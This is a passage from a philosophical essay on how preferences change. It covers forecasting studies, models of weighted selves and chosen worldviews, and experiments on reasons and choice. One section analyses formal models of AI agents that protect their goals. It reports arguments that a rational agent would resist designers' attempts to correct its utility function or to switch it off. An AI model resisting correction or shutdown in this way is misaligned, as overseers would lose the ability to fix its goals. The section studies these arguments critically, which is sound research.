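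That conclusion is too strong for four studies. The statistical test has more than 2,000 degrees of freedom, so it treats the thousands of participants, rather than the 48 studies, as separate pieces of evidence. One more study of new parents or recent converts could change the top row substantially. Mathony and Messerli also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people made their forecasts by imagining the event or by thinking about how it affects others. If they thought about others, the result supports learning from testimony but provides no evidence about imagination.

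Still, the result makes it harder to treat transformative choices as a special case. Mathony and Messerli suggest that people may forecast familiar events no better than unfamiliar ones because their memories of familiar events are inaccurate too. If errors of this size made rational choice impossible, few choices about holidays or jobs would be rational either. In a more recent review, *Affective forecasting* (2025), the Happier Lives Institute concludes that donors and policymakers probably undervalue work on mental illness and chronic pain, because these are hard to imagine and people do not get used to them. It recommends relying on people's reports of how they feel rather than on intuition. A prospective parent could likewise trust parents' reports over her own idea of what parenthood would be like.

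None of this would have helped the man who feared becoming boring, because he and the father he would become disagreed about what made a life good. His forecast was right, and he could also have predicted that he would be happy.

### Pettigrew's weighted selves

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a committee. Each self has a weight and assigns a utility to every option. An option's overall value is the weighted average of these utilities.

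Suppose the student has finished her physics degree. She can stay in her home town near her sister or leave for an observatory abroad. She now scores staying at 8 and leaving at 4. She expects that in fifteen years she will care more about research and will score staying at 5 and leaving at 10.

| Weight of present self | Weight of later self | Staying | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 |
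| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 |

She should stay if her present self has a weight above 5/9, or about 0.56, and leave if it has less. She does not need to know the later scores exactly. If 60 per cent of people like her who left would score leaving at 12, and 40 per cent at 7, Pettigrew would let her use the average, 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 7 = 10. This is also his answer to Paul, because it assigns probabilities to the unknown value of an experience, as to any other unknown. The probabilities may be poor if people misjudge how much they will change, which surveys can measure.

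Past selves count too, partly because people benefit from sacrifices they made earlier. Suppose the student gave up her weekends at sixteen to study astronomy, and would have scored staying at 2 and leaving at 9. With weights of 0.2 for that self, 0.5 for the present one and 0.3 for the later one, leaving scores 6.8 and staying 5.9. Without the sixteen-year-old, and with the other two weights in the same proportion, staying would score about 6.9 and leaving about 6.3. Some readers will think she owes her younger self this much. But few would say that an accountant who wanted to drive trains at four owes anything to that younger self, and it is not obvious where the obligation begins.

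### Who sets the weights

The present self sets the weights, since no one else can. Pettigrew thinks that rationality in the strict sense puts few limits on them, but that some weights are more reasonable than others. Following Parfit, he gives more weight to selves that share more memories, beliefs and values with the present one. Someone who despises money but studies business because she expects to come to love it would feel alienated from her own choice.

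This advice is sensible for the business student, but it also allows the Russian nobleman to give almost no weight to the landowner he fears becoming, since they share few values, and to tie up the estate. The landowner can later discount the young socialist for the same reason and demand the estate back. Both weightings are reasonable by Pettigrew's standard, so his wife still does not know what to do.

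Yoaav Isaacs would avoid the problem by telling people to act on their present beliefs and utilities. The student's present utilities favor staying by 8 to 4, so she should stay unless her present preferences include a concern for what she will want later. People's preferences usually do include this concern, which makes the view less harsh than it sounds. But the view also allows her to thwart her later self whenever she lacks that concern, and most people would call that imprudent.

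Isaacs also objects that Pettigrew adds numbers that have no common unit. A utility function represents one self's preferences, and halving all its numbers leaves those preferences unchanged, including preferences over gambles. If we halve the later self's scores, she gives staying 2.5 and leaving 5. With equal weights, staying now wins by 5.25 to 4.5, although it lost before. So the weights mean nothing until someone fixes how large a point is for each self.

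Economists face the same problem when they add up the welfare of different people. It may be a little easier within one life, because someone who has had both sets of preferences can try to say which she felt more strongly. But she can do so only afterwards and from memory, when she already holds one of the points of view she is comparing.

### Choosing a worldview

The table leaves open whether the student would become the research-minded later self if she stayed. After fifteen years near her sister, she may well still like living there. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) makes this possibility explicit in an economic model where people adopt worldviews, which determine how they judge their experiences. In judging a possible future, people differ in how much weight they give to their current worldview and to the one they would have then.

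At each step, the person picks the next worldview, α′, that makes this sum as large as possible:

(1 − λ) × U(α′, x) + λ × U(α, x)

Here α is her present worldview and x is what she would do if she adopted α′. U(α, x) is how good x is according to α. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how inflexible she is. At 0, she judges a future entirely by the worldview she would have in it, and at 1, entirely by her present one.

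In the student's example, if she keeps her present worldview she will stay, and both terms use the same score, so the sum is 8. If she adopts the research worldview she will leave, and the sum is (1 − λ) × 10 + λ × 4, or 10 − 6λ, so she changes if λ is below 1/3. With λ at 0.5, changing scores 7 and she stays, although equal weights favoured leaving in Pettigrew's sum. The results differ because Pettigrew's sum for staying included the low score of a later self who would exist only if she left.

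Bernheim and colleagues use the model to predict that a temporary ban can change people permanently if it lasts long enough. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the student has to go abroad because there is no work in her home town for some years. Each year abroad is worth 4 to her if she keeps her old worldview, and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 if she adopts the research worldview. But if she adopts it, she will not want to come home, because her new self values staying abroad at 10 a year and going back to her old life and outlook at only 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9. She can foresee this, so if the ban is short she will keep her old worldview and wait. If it is long, and she cares less about distant years, she will adopt the new one and stay abroad after the ban ends.

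Someone who believes tastes are fixed, as Stigler and Becker do, would expect the student to come home unless she had built up skills or friendships abroad. Most people do build these up, so it would take careful work to tell the two explanations apart. The prediction also affects Elster's account of sour grapes, in which one way to expose a preference that had merely adapted was to offer people the lost option again. In this model, the student adapted because her old life was unavailable, but she would still turn it down if it were offered again, so this test would not expose her preference as adapted.

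Like Pettigrew's model, this one assumes that scores under different worldviews share a common unit, but here the assumption has odder results. Suppose one worldview gives every option a higher score than another. Bernheim and colleagues prove that, if λ is neither 0 nor 1, a person choosing between the two always ends up with the worldview with the higher scores, though she may get there in several steps. She adopts it because it gives every option a higher score, not because she has found anything good in her options that she had missed. Her reason for the new preferences is a benefit of having them, like the $10,000 that the student's uncle offered her for preferring medicine. The model assumes that she can acquire preferences for that kind of reason.

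## Formal models of agents that can rewrite their own goals

A person cannot easily give herself a preference just because her life would satisfy it better than it satisfies her current ones. A computer program that can edit its own code might do this in one step, for example by replacing a desire for something difficult with a desire for something easy. Kavka's toxin puzzle would not prevent this, because the program would be changing its code rather than trying to reason its way to an attitude. Researchers who study artificial agents have asked whether a rational agent with this power would use it, and the standard answer is that it would leave its goals alone.

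### The argument that a rational agent protects its goal

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any advanced AI system would protect its goals unless its designers took care to prevent this. In the transcript of a 2008 conference presentation, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system with a goal takes the actions it expects to serve that goal best.
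2. Changing its own software affects everything it does afterwards. A better algorithm pays off for ever, so the system has a strong reason to improve itself.
3. A change that altered its goal by mistake would do damage for ever. Before it changes anything, the system therefore needs to know exactly what its goals are. It will remove any circular preferences, which others could exploit, and write what is left as a utility function.
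4. Judged by that utility function, a future in which the system pursues some other goal is usually a bad one. The system will therefore guard the function against change.

Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who could give it the goal of burning them. The argument does not depend on what the goal is, but it assumes that the designers supplied one, perhaps implicitly in the code, and that the system only has to make it explicit.

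Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, argues that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. He can foresee that he would then kill people, and he now ranks that outcome very low. For the same reason, a machine that wants only paperclips will want to go on wanting paperclips.

The case of Gandhi is persuasive partly because he presumably believes that killing is wrong, which would be a reason to refuse the pill. That kind of reason doesn't apply to every goal. A stamp collector offered a pill that would make her collect coins has no such belief about coins, so it is much less obvious that she would be irrational to take it.

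Yudkowsky concludes that an agent will not correct a bad goal as it gets smarter. An agent that misunderstands general relativity will probably correct the mistake as it improves, because the mistake makes its goals harder to achieve, but having the wrong goal does not make that goal harder to achieve. This argument assumes, as Hume did, that no amount of knowledge determines what to want, so someone has to specify the goal separately. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed in a comment that such errors do not fix themselves. He suggested building a system that wants to defer to human judgement, including the judgements people would reach on reflection, so that it would replace its temporary settings with better ones.

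Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the system for every moment its stored utility function equals zero. A system short of memory might delete a part of its utility function that it never expects to use. And a system might make itself value revenge, and let its enemies see this, to deter them. The third exception is the most interesting, because people and governments have reason to do something similar.

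Other philosophers doubt how far the argument generalises. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to ask what agents would do if their basic desires were selected at random. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the result is that such agents are biased towards preserving their desires but won't necessarily do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out a gap in the parallel argument that AI systems will resist being switched off. Something that helps with one of an agent's goals can hinder the others, so we cannot predict whether the agent will pursue it without knowing all its goals and their weights. An agent with ten goals might likewise do better overall by dropping one of them.

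### Three ways of valuing the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and looked for cases where it fails. At each step, their agent acts in the world and selects the utility function it will have at the next step, which may be its current one. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do, given everything that has happened so far, and a new utility function usually changes the policy too. They take the first utility function as given, assume that it captures what the designers want, and use it to measure the agent's performance throughout.

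The agent values a plan by adding up the utility it expects at each step, and it discounts later steps:

value = u(now) + γ × u(next step) + γ² × u(the step after) + …

Here γ is between 0 and 1, and u is at most 1 at every step. The formula doesn't specify which utility function should score a future step or which policy the agent expects to be following by then. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ in these two respects.

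| Agent | Utility function that scores a future step | Policy it expects to follow at that step |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present one |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have by then |

Suppose an agent has ten steps left. If it keeps its present goal, it will make one paperclip per step, each worth 1 under that goal. It could instead switch to a goal under which every step is worth 10 whatever happens, and it would then make no paperclips. For simplicity, this example ignores discounting and the limit of 1 on utility.

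| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 10 = 100 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Either |
| Realistic | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 0 = 0 | Keeps its goal |

The ignorant agent scores the future by paperclips but overlooks that changing its goal would make it stop producing them. It therefore sees no difference between the two plans and may switch goals by accident.

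Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent's best possible plan is to adopt a utility function that gives 1 to everything. This plan achieves the maximum possible value, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). They also prove that, for the ignorant agent, two plans that differ only in how it modifies itself always have the same value, so it may modify itself at any step or not at all.

The theorem about the realistic agent is the one that supports Omohundro. The theorem, which is proved one step at a time, is that if the agent's first policy is the best one by its original utility function, every later version of the agent will also act as well as possible by that function.

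1. Suppose that the agent's policy at some step is still the best one by the original function. At the first step, this is true by assumption.
2. Now suppose the agent adopts a new policy that would do worse by that function after some observation it might make. It gives every possible observation some probability, so the new policy has a lower expected value than the original one.
3. The agent could have kept the original policy, so adopting the new one was not the best it could do. This contradicts the first step. Any policy it does adopt must therefore be as good as the original, and the same argument applies at the next step.

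The realistic agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already shown that, under some usual assumptions, agents would not choose to modify their utility functions. But Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result establishes only that at least one of the agent's best policies leaves its goal alone. This is also true of the ignorant agent, even though other policies it values just as highly would ruin it. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues covers all the realistic agent's best policies.

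### What the theorem takes for granted

Everitt and colleagues admit it is "nearly tautological" that the realistic agent does well by its original goal, because it is defined as maximising that goal. The theorem covers agents that foresee their own changes and score them by their present goal, but it doesn't show that a rational agent must score them this way. In Bernheim and colleagues' model of worldviews, the realistic agent would be a completely inflexible person (λ = 1) and the hedonistic agent a completely flexible one (λ = 0). With the paperclip numbers, anyone with λ below 0.9 would switch. Most people seem to be in between, and few would call them all irrational.

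One advantage of the realistic agent is that it only ever uses one utility function, so it doesn't need a common unit for comparing points from different goals. The hedonistic agent must compare 1 point from its old goal with 10 points from its new one, and Isaacs objected to Pettigrew that such points have no common unit.

The proof also assumes that nothing in the world responds to the agent's choice of goal. Suppose a visitor offers it 50 paperclips to change its goal for good. By its present goal, changing is now worth 50 and refusing is worth 10, so a realistic agent should accept. The system that makes itself vengeful to deter its enemies has a similar reason to change its goal. In these models, wanting to keep a goal is therefore a derived preference. The agent wants to keep its goal because it believes that doing so will produce more paperclips, and if that belief changes, it has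 no further reason to keep the goal.

Preserving the goal can also cause problems. If the designers got the initial utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they built the agent to revise its utility function as it learns, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer does so. A student who treated her preferences this way would gladly learn more about jobs in physics, because that could only help her get what she already wants. But she would refuse to spend the spring thinking about what matters in life if she expected to end up caring about something else.

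### Agents that make small mistakes

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show that whether an almost perfectly rational agent almost perfectly preserves its goal depends on the kind of mistake it makes. They use the same model to calculate the most value the agent could lose from step t onwards. In the table, ε is the size of the error. The last column takes ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, so the most an agent could achieve is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

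| The agent's error | Greatest loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its choices fall short of the best ones by up to ε | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a limit of 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 0.07 at step 20, 0.61 at step 40, all 10 from step 67 |
| Its utility function is slightly wrong | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Its beliefs about the world are slightly wrong | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 at every step |
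| It discounts the future at the wrong rate | Depends on the right and wrong rates | Does not grow with time |

Only the first error gets worse with time, and it does so exponentially, because the agent discounts future losses. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 1 that begins 44 steps from now counts today as 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may therefore adopt a new policy that behaves perfectly for 44 steps and then does serious damage. The more heavily the agent discounts the future, the sooner this can happen.

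An agent with slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function still makes the best choices by its own standards, so it preserves its errors without reducing or increasing them.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. But every real agent sometimes chooses badly, so the exact theorem is weak evidence that a real agent's goals would last. Finding out whether existing language models have stable preferences requires testing them. In this model, the agent's goal changes because the agent was careless and not because it had a reason to change the goal, much as the student's goal might change because she slept badly.

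### Whether it is irrational to drop a goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. People who expect AI systems to protect their goals usually say that an extremely intelligent system could have any goal, so they can appeal only to means-rationality. They also cannot appeal to moral beliefs like Gandhi's, because their conclusion is meant to cover every rational agent, including those without such beliefs.

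In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a certain button on the first day, but she paints all day and doesn't press it. On the first day, she has the goal and does the painting it requires. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal that painting would serve. Southan and colleagues conclude that she is not means-irrational on either day. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and deny only that an agent who drops one has made a mistake about means.

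Some philosophical accounts of instrumental rationality make it easier to accept that an agent can rationally change its own goals. Under the wide-scope interpretation described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, rationality forbids only the combination of having an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending the means. A person can avoid this combination by intending the means, dropping the end, or dropping the belief. The entry reports the objection that these options do not seem equally rational, since giving up a belief just because it is inconvenient looks worse than the other two.

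The obvious reply is that Marian goes wrong on the first day. She still wants the wall to be blue and can see that it won't be unless she presses the button, but she doesn't press it. If she had needed to order more paint that day and hadn't, everyone would agree that she had neglected a necessary means, and not pressing the button seems no different.

Southan and colleagues answer that losing the goal is different from losing the means. It would normally be irrational to make sure now that one will lack the means one needs later. But if Marian will lack the goal itself, she will never fail at a goal she has at the time, because she will no longer be aiming for a blue wall when the wall stays white.

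This answer moves the question from whether Marian neglects a means to whether she ends up failing. People can be means-irrational without failing, as when someone forgets to order paint and a neighbour happens to bring some. The answer also depends on what Marian wants. If she prefers a blue wall to a white one, her preference is about the wall, and a white wall is worse by that preference whatever she will think of it tomorrow. On the first day she can bring about either wall, and she picks the one she disprefers, which is a failure by the most ordinary standard in decision theory. Some wants lapse harmlessly. A hungry man who wants lunch loses nothing if his hunger goes away before he eats. Likewise, if Marian wants to paint the wall only for as long as she feels like painting it, she has no reason to press the button.

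It is difficult to build an agent that is as indifferent to losing any of its goals as the hungry man is to losing his. If it tries to do well by whatever goals it has at the time, it is the hedonistic agent and will give itself easier ones. If it only tries to avoid failing at goals while it has them, it will drop any goal it might fail at. Neither agent is quite what Southan and colleagues have in mind, since they are not proposing a rule for an agent to follow, but these problems suggest that indifference to losing one's goals is harder to describe coherently than it sounds.

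So the reply seems right about an agent that still has a preference about the world and chooses to lose it. But people also lose goals without choosing to. Suppose Marian steps back after the first day and decides that blue looks hideous. She has changed her mind about the blue wall, and from then on she has no preference that a white wall would frustrate. A realistic agent never does this, because in Everitt and colleagues' model its utility function changes only when it selects a new one, and it judges every selection by the function it already has. The model leaves out reconsidering, which is what the student says she did, so the theorem cannot show that she was irrational.

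### When a goal stops making sense

An agent may be unable to keep its goal unchanged even if it wants to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum theory, which doesn't treat atoms as clearly defined objects. Its goal now refers to things missing from its model of the world, and it cannot plan until it decides what the goal means.

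In de Blanc's model, programmers write a utility function for the states in the agent's first picture of the world, and a fixed procedure translates it into any later picture. The procedure matches each new state to one or more old states, with a probability for each match. It chooses the matching under which each picture best reproduces the other's predictions about the effects of the agent's actions and what the agent will see. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it matches, weighted by those probabilities.

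De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand on the right-hand one. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers there are five squares. In the best matching of new squares to old ones that his program found in ten runs, the two ends match the old ends, the second square matches the old second, and the fourth matches the old third. The middle square matches the old second and third about equally. The agent therefore assigns a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other square, as one would hope.

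The result is less obvious if the agent wanted to stand on the second square from the left. The second square still gets 1, but the middle square now gets about 0.5, because it half matches the old second square. The agent now prefers the middle square to the fourth, though it was indifferent between the second-best squares of its old corridor. This is a little like Richardson's account of making a vague end precise, except that de Blanc has a formula for the best fit. His formula depends only on how the two models of the world correspond, and not on why anyone would want to stand on a particular square. He calls the method ad hoc, and it is practical only for small models.

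Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by defining utility over the agent's actions and observations, which stay the same kind of thing whatever the agent believes about physics. de Blanc finds that approach unsatisfactory when it amounts to maximising a reward signal, because the signal only stands in for the changes people want in the world. Hibbard instead proposes that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from that model. His later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the agent should keep updating its utility function as its model improves. But an agent that maximises its current, approximate function may treat the next update as a threat and try to remove it. Hibbard therefore makes the updates part of the agent's definition, rather than actions it chooses to maximise utility. Such an agent would be more like Marian when she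 changes her mind about blue than when she ignores the button.

### An agent that starts without a single goal

All these models begin with a utility function. Michele Campolo, an independent researcher, describes in a 2026 essay how an agent might begin without one. His agent starts as a wanton in Frankfurt's sense, with no view about which of its desires should move it. Reflexes, habits, emotions and other forces push it towards different actions, and it takes the action with the strongest total push. Its reasoning affects one of these forces, its sense of what is worth doing.

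Suppose an animal looking for food in a maze comes across some water. Hunger pushes it towards the food with a strength of 6, and thirst pushes it towards the water with a strength of 3. If it also reasons that it may not find water again, and this adds 4, the total for water is 7 and it stops to drink.

In Campolo's account, an agent learns to reason because reasoning helps with many tasks. If its reasoning becomes general enough, the agent can reason about itself. It then notices that several forces move it, including its sense of what is worth doing, and that this sense could be mistaken. Acting on reliable ways of working out what is worth doing seems more worthwhile to it than acting on whichever force is strongest. It has now formed a preference about what should move it, so it is no longer a wanton.

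Campolo also argues that the agent will act morally. For this, he assumes that agents who know enough and reason for long enough will agree about what matters, including that reducing suffering is worthwhile. Yudkowsky assumes nearly the opposite, and Carlsmith worries that people could learn the same facts in a different order and end up with different values, which counts against Campolo's assumption. But an agent could come to endorse its own reasoning even if that assumption is false. An agent that had concluded that paperclips matter most might be just as keen to be moved by its reasoning as one that wanted to relieve suffering.

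Even the narrower claim is a sketch. Campolo gives no formal account of how the reasoning works, and at the crucial point he predicts only that being moved by reasoning will seem better to the agent. Since the agent makes that comparison by reasoning, it is not surprising that she prefers reasoning. Someone who trusted her emotions more might consult them instead.

Still, the account covers a stage that the argument for goal preservation leaves out. Omohundro says that a system with conflicting goals, such as playing chess and playing draughts, must decide how to weigh them before it can write down a utility function to protect. It therefore cannot use that function to choose the weights.

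## Laboratory experiments on people giving and weighing reasons

People often have to choose before they have decided how to weigh their goals. Someone choosing between a secure life and an interesting one may never have considered how much security she would give up for a more interesting life. Psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence that people in this position work out a preference on the spot, and that how the question is asked affects the preference they reach. Psychologists call such preferences "constructed".

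### Prices and choices that disagree

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked students to choose between pairs of bets like these:

- a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1
- a risky bet, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Later the students priced each bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students named a higher price for the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one.

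Few students chose the risky bet and then put a higher price on the safe one, although carelessness would have produced mistakes in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people naming a price start from the sum they could win and do not come down far enough, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the chances. If so, the students had no single ranking of the bets behind both their choices and their prices. The two psychologists found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the result, using real money and tighter controls, but found it again.

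These preferences are open to a money pump. Suppose someone would pay $5 for the risky bet, prefers the safe one, and would sell the safe one for $4. A trader can sell her the risky bet for $5, swap it for the safe one, and buy that back for $4, leaving her a dollar poorer. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made trades like these with students, and the reversals largely stopped after a few rounds. People can therefore learn to avoid the inconsistency, though they learn from losing money only that something has to change, not whether the price or the choice was wrong.

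### Reasons for choosing and reasons for rejecting

Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, proposed that people facing a hard decision look for reasons, or make them up, to justify their choice to themselves and to others. In one of their examples, two parents want sole custody of a child. Parent A is average in everything. Parent B has a good income and is very close to the child, but travels a lot for work and has minor health problems. Of the people asked which parent should get custody, 64 per cent chose B, as did 55 per cent of those asked which parent should be denied it.

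Awarding custody to one parent means denying it to the other, so those two figures should add up to about 100, but they add up to 119. Shafir and colleagues proposed that people look for reasons in favour when choosing and reasons against when rejecting, and that B gave them more of both.

The finding behind this explanation has not held up. In 2018 an international project called Many Labs 2 gave the problem to nearly 8,000 people, and B's two figures added up to about 93. A change in attitudes to parents who travel would not easily explain this result, because it should have lowered one figure and raised the other.

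A second example has replicated better. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer ended the next day, but they could pay $5 to keep it open for one more day. Of the students told they had passed, 54 per cent bought the holiday, as did 57 per cent of those told they had failed. Of those told the result would not come out until the extra day, only 32 per cent bought it, and 61 per cent paid to wait. Ignazio Ziano and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger replication in 2021.

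A student who passes an exam can take a holiday to celebrate, and one who fails can take it to recover. A student who does not yet know her result has neither reason, although she would probably go in either case. By the usual standard, she wastes $5 if she pays to learn the result before buying the holiday, because it will not affect what she does. She could reply that she likes to know why she is taking a holiday before she buys it, and that $5 is a small price for that.

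People also look for reasons to choose an option by comparing it with the others. Suppose students are choosing between a cheap room far from the university and an expensive one nearby. If the landlord adds a third room that is just as far away as the cheap one but costs more, nobody will want it, but the cheap room becomes more popular. This is called the attraction effect. In 1989 Itamar Simonson argued that being clearly better than another option gives people an easy reason to cite, and found a stronger effect among people who expected to have to justify their choice. In Dietrich and List's model, this advantage would be a property of the room in its context that motivates the students.

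### Thinking about why

All this suggests that people want reasons, but not that having reasons makes them choose better. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues had students evaluate five posters and take one home. According to Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous pictures of animals, including cats with captions. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote why they had chosen their degree subject.

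The second group rated the paintings at about 7 out of 9 and the funny posters at about 4, and 95 per cent of them took a painting. More than a third of the students who had analysed their reasons in writing took a funny poster. When the experimenters contacted everyone three weeks later, these students were less satisfied with their posters than the second group.

Wilson and colleagues think that people asked for reasons give whichever ones sound plausible and are easy to put into words. People can easily say why a cat in a hammock is funny but struggle to say what is good about a Monet. The students then took their own lists as evidence of what they liked, and after a few weeks their old taste returned.

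The experimenters decided who wrote about the posters, so the difference in choices is good evidence that giving reasons can change a preference. The drop in satisfaction is harder to interpret, because people may tire of a funny poster whatever their reason for choosing it, and too few of the students who didn't write about the posters chose a funny one for a useful comparison.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared students' preferences with those of experts. In one study, 49 students rated strawberry jams, and those who analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts than those who did not. In another, 243 students chose college courses, and analysing reasons also made their choices agree less with expert opinion.

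That shows the students did worse only if the experts were right about what they should like. Experts may know which course has the better teacher, but a student who likes a runny jam has hardly made a mistake. The poster study has a better standard because it compares the students' choices with their own later feelings. Even so, it only supports a warning about reasons people give quickly and on request. The student who moved from medicine to physics spent weeks deciding and tried to picture the working days, which is closer to what Williams had in mind. But she should worry if she found security easier to describe than what she loved about medicine.

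### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed about 13 per cent of the swaps at once. They caught no more than about a quarter, even counting the times they said later that they had suspected something.

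The rest explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. One man said that he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked was not wearing any. The experimenters found that these explanations were about as detailed, emotional and certain as the ones people gave for their real choices. In 2010 the same research group ran a similar trick on 180 supermarket shoppers, who tasted jams and smelled teas and noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

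The earrings the man cited cannot have caused a choice he did not make, so sincere explanations can be false. The experiments show that a fluent and confident account of one's reasons is weak evidence that those reasons influenced the choice. They do not show that people also invent their ordinary explanations, even though the two kinds look alike. The man may well like earrings in general. People also choose between strangers' faces in a few seconds and for no purpose, and would presumably notice a mistake in a more important choice, such as being enrolled in the wrong degree.

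### Whether choosing changes what people like

Psychologists had believed since the 1950s that people come to like what they have chosen. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods, let them keep one of two as a gift, and then asked them to rate everything again. They rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Hundreds of later studies used the same design.

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this design can produce the result even when nobody's preferences have changed. For example, two hypothetical shoppers might have fixed tastes but give ratings that are sometimes off by a point.

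| | True liking for toaster and radio | First rating | Choice | Second rating | Apparent change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shopper | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 | Toaster | 6 and 4 | +2 |
| Second shopper | 4 and 6 | 5 and 5 | Radio | 4 and 6 | +2 |

Each shopper picks the item she really likes better, and her second rating happens to be accurate. Her choice only reveals a preference that her first rating missed, but the experimenter sees the chosen item rise by a point and the rejected one fall by a point, and wrongly concludes that choosing changed her mind. Chen and Risen tested this by asking some people to choose only after they had rated everything twice. The gap between the items they would later choose and reject still widened from the first rating to the second.

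Better designs have found a smaller but real effect. In 2021, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 studies that compared people who chose after the first rating with people who chose only after the second. Choosing before the second rating widened the gap by about 0.4 standard deviations. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen too briefly to see, but the screen showed only nonsense. The choices therefore could not reflect anyone's taste, yet people later gave higher ratings to the places they thought they had picked. When a computer picked for them, their ratings did not change.

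Choice blindness experiments also avoid Chen and Risen's problem, because people end up with the option they had turned down. In 2014 Johansson and colleagues showed participants the same pairs of faces a second time and found that those who had accepted a swapped photograph were more likely to choose the face they had first rejected.

Giving reasons seems to add to the effect. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered some of 140 people's answers to a political survey so that the answers expressed the opposite view. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. Some only had to confirm their answers, while others also had to argue for them. Both groups moved towards the false answers and were still closer to them a week later, but the people who had argued moved considerably further. The experimenters got the same result with another 232 people.

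So the view that reasons cause preferences is partly compatible with the view that they come afterwards. A person can invent a reason for something she never chose, and that reason can then help make her want it. Her new view might even be justified, if her arguments are good. But she looked for arguments on that side only because someone had tricked her, and with a different alteration she would have found arguments for the other side.

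### Arguments for a rule

Other experimenters have asked whether people will change their preferences once they see that those preferences are incoherent. In the classic case, from the French economist Maurice Allais, one of 100 numbered tickets will be drawn, and a person makes two separate choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
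|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B but D to C. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both options, so it seems that this column should not affect the choice. Without it, A is the same as C, and B is the same as D, so someone who chooses A over B should also choose C over D. This requirement is called the independence axiom, or the sure-thing principle, and anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies it.

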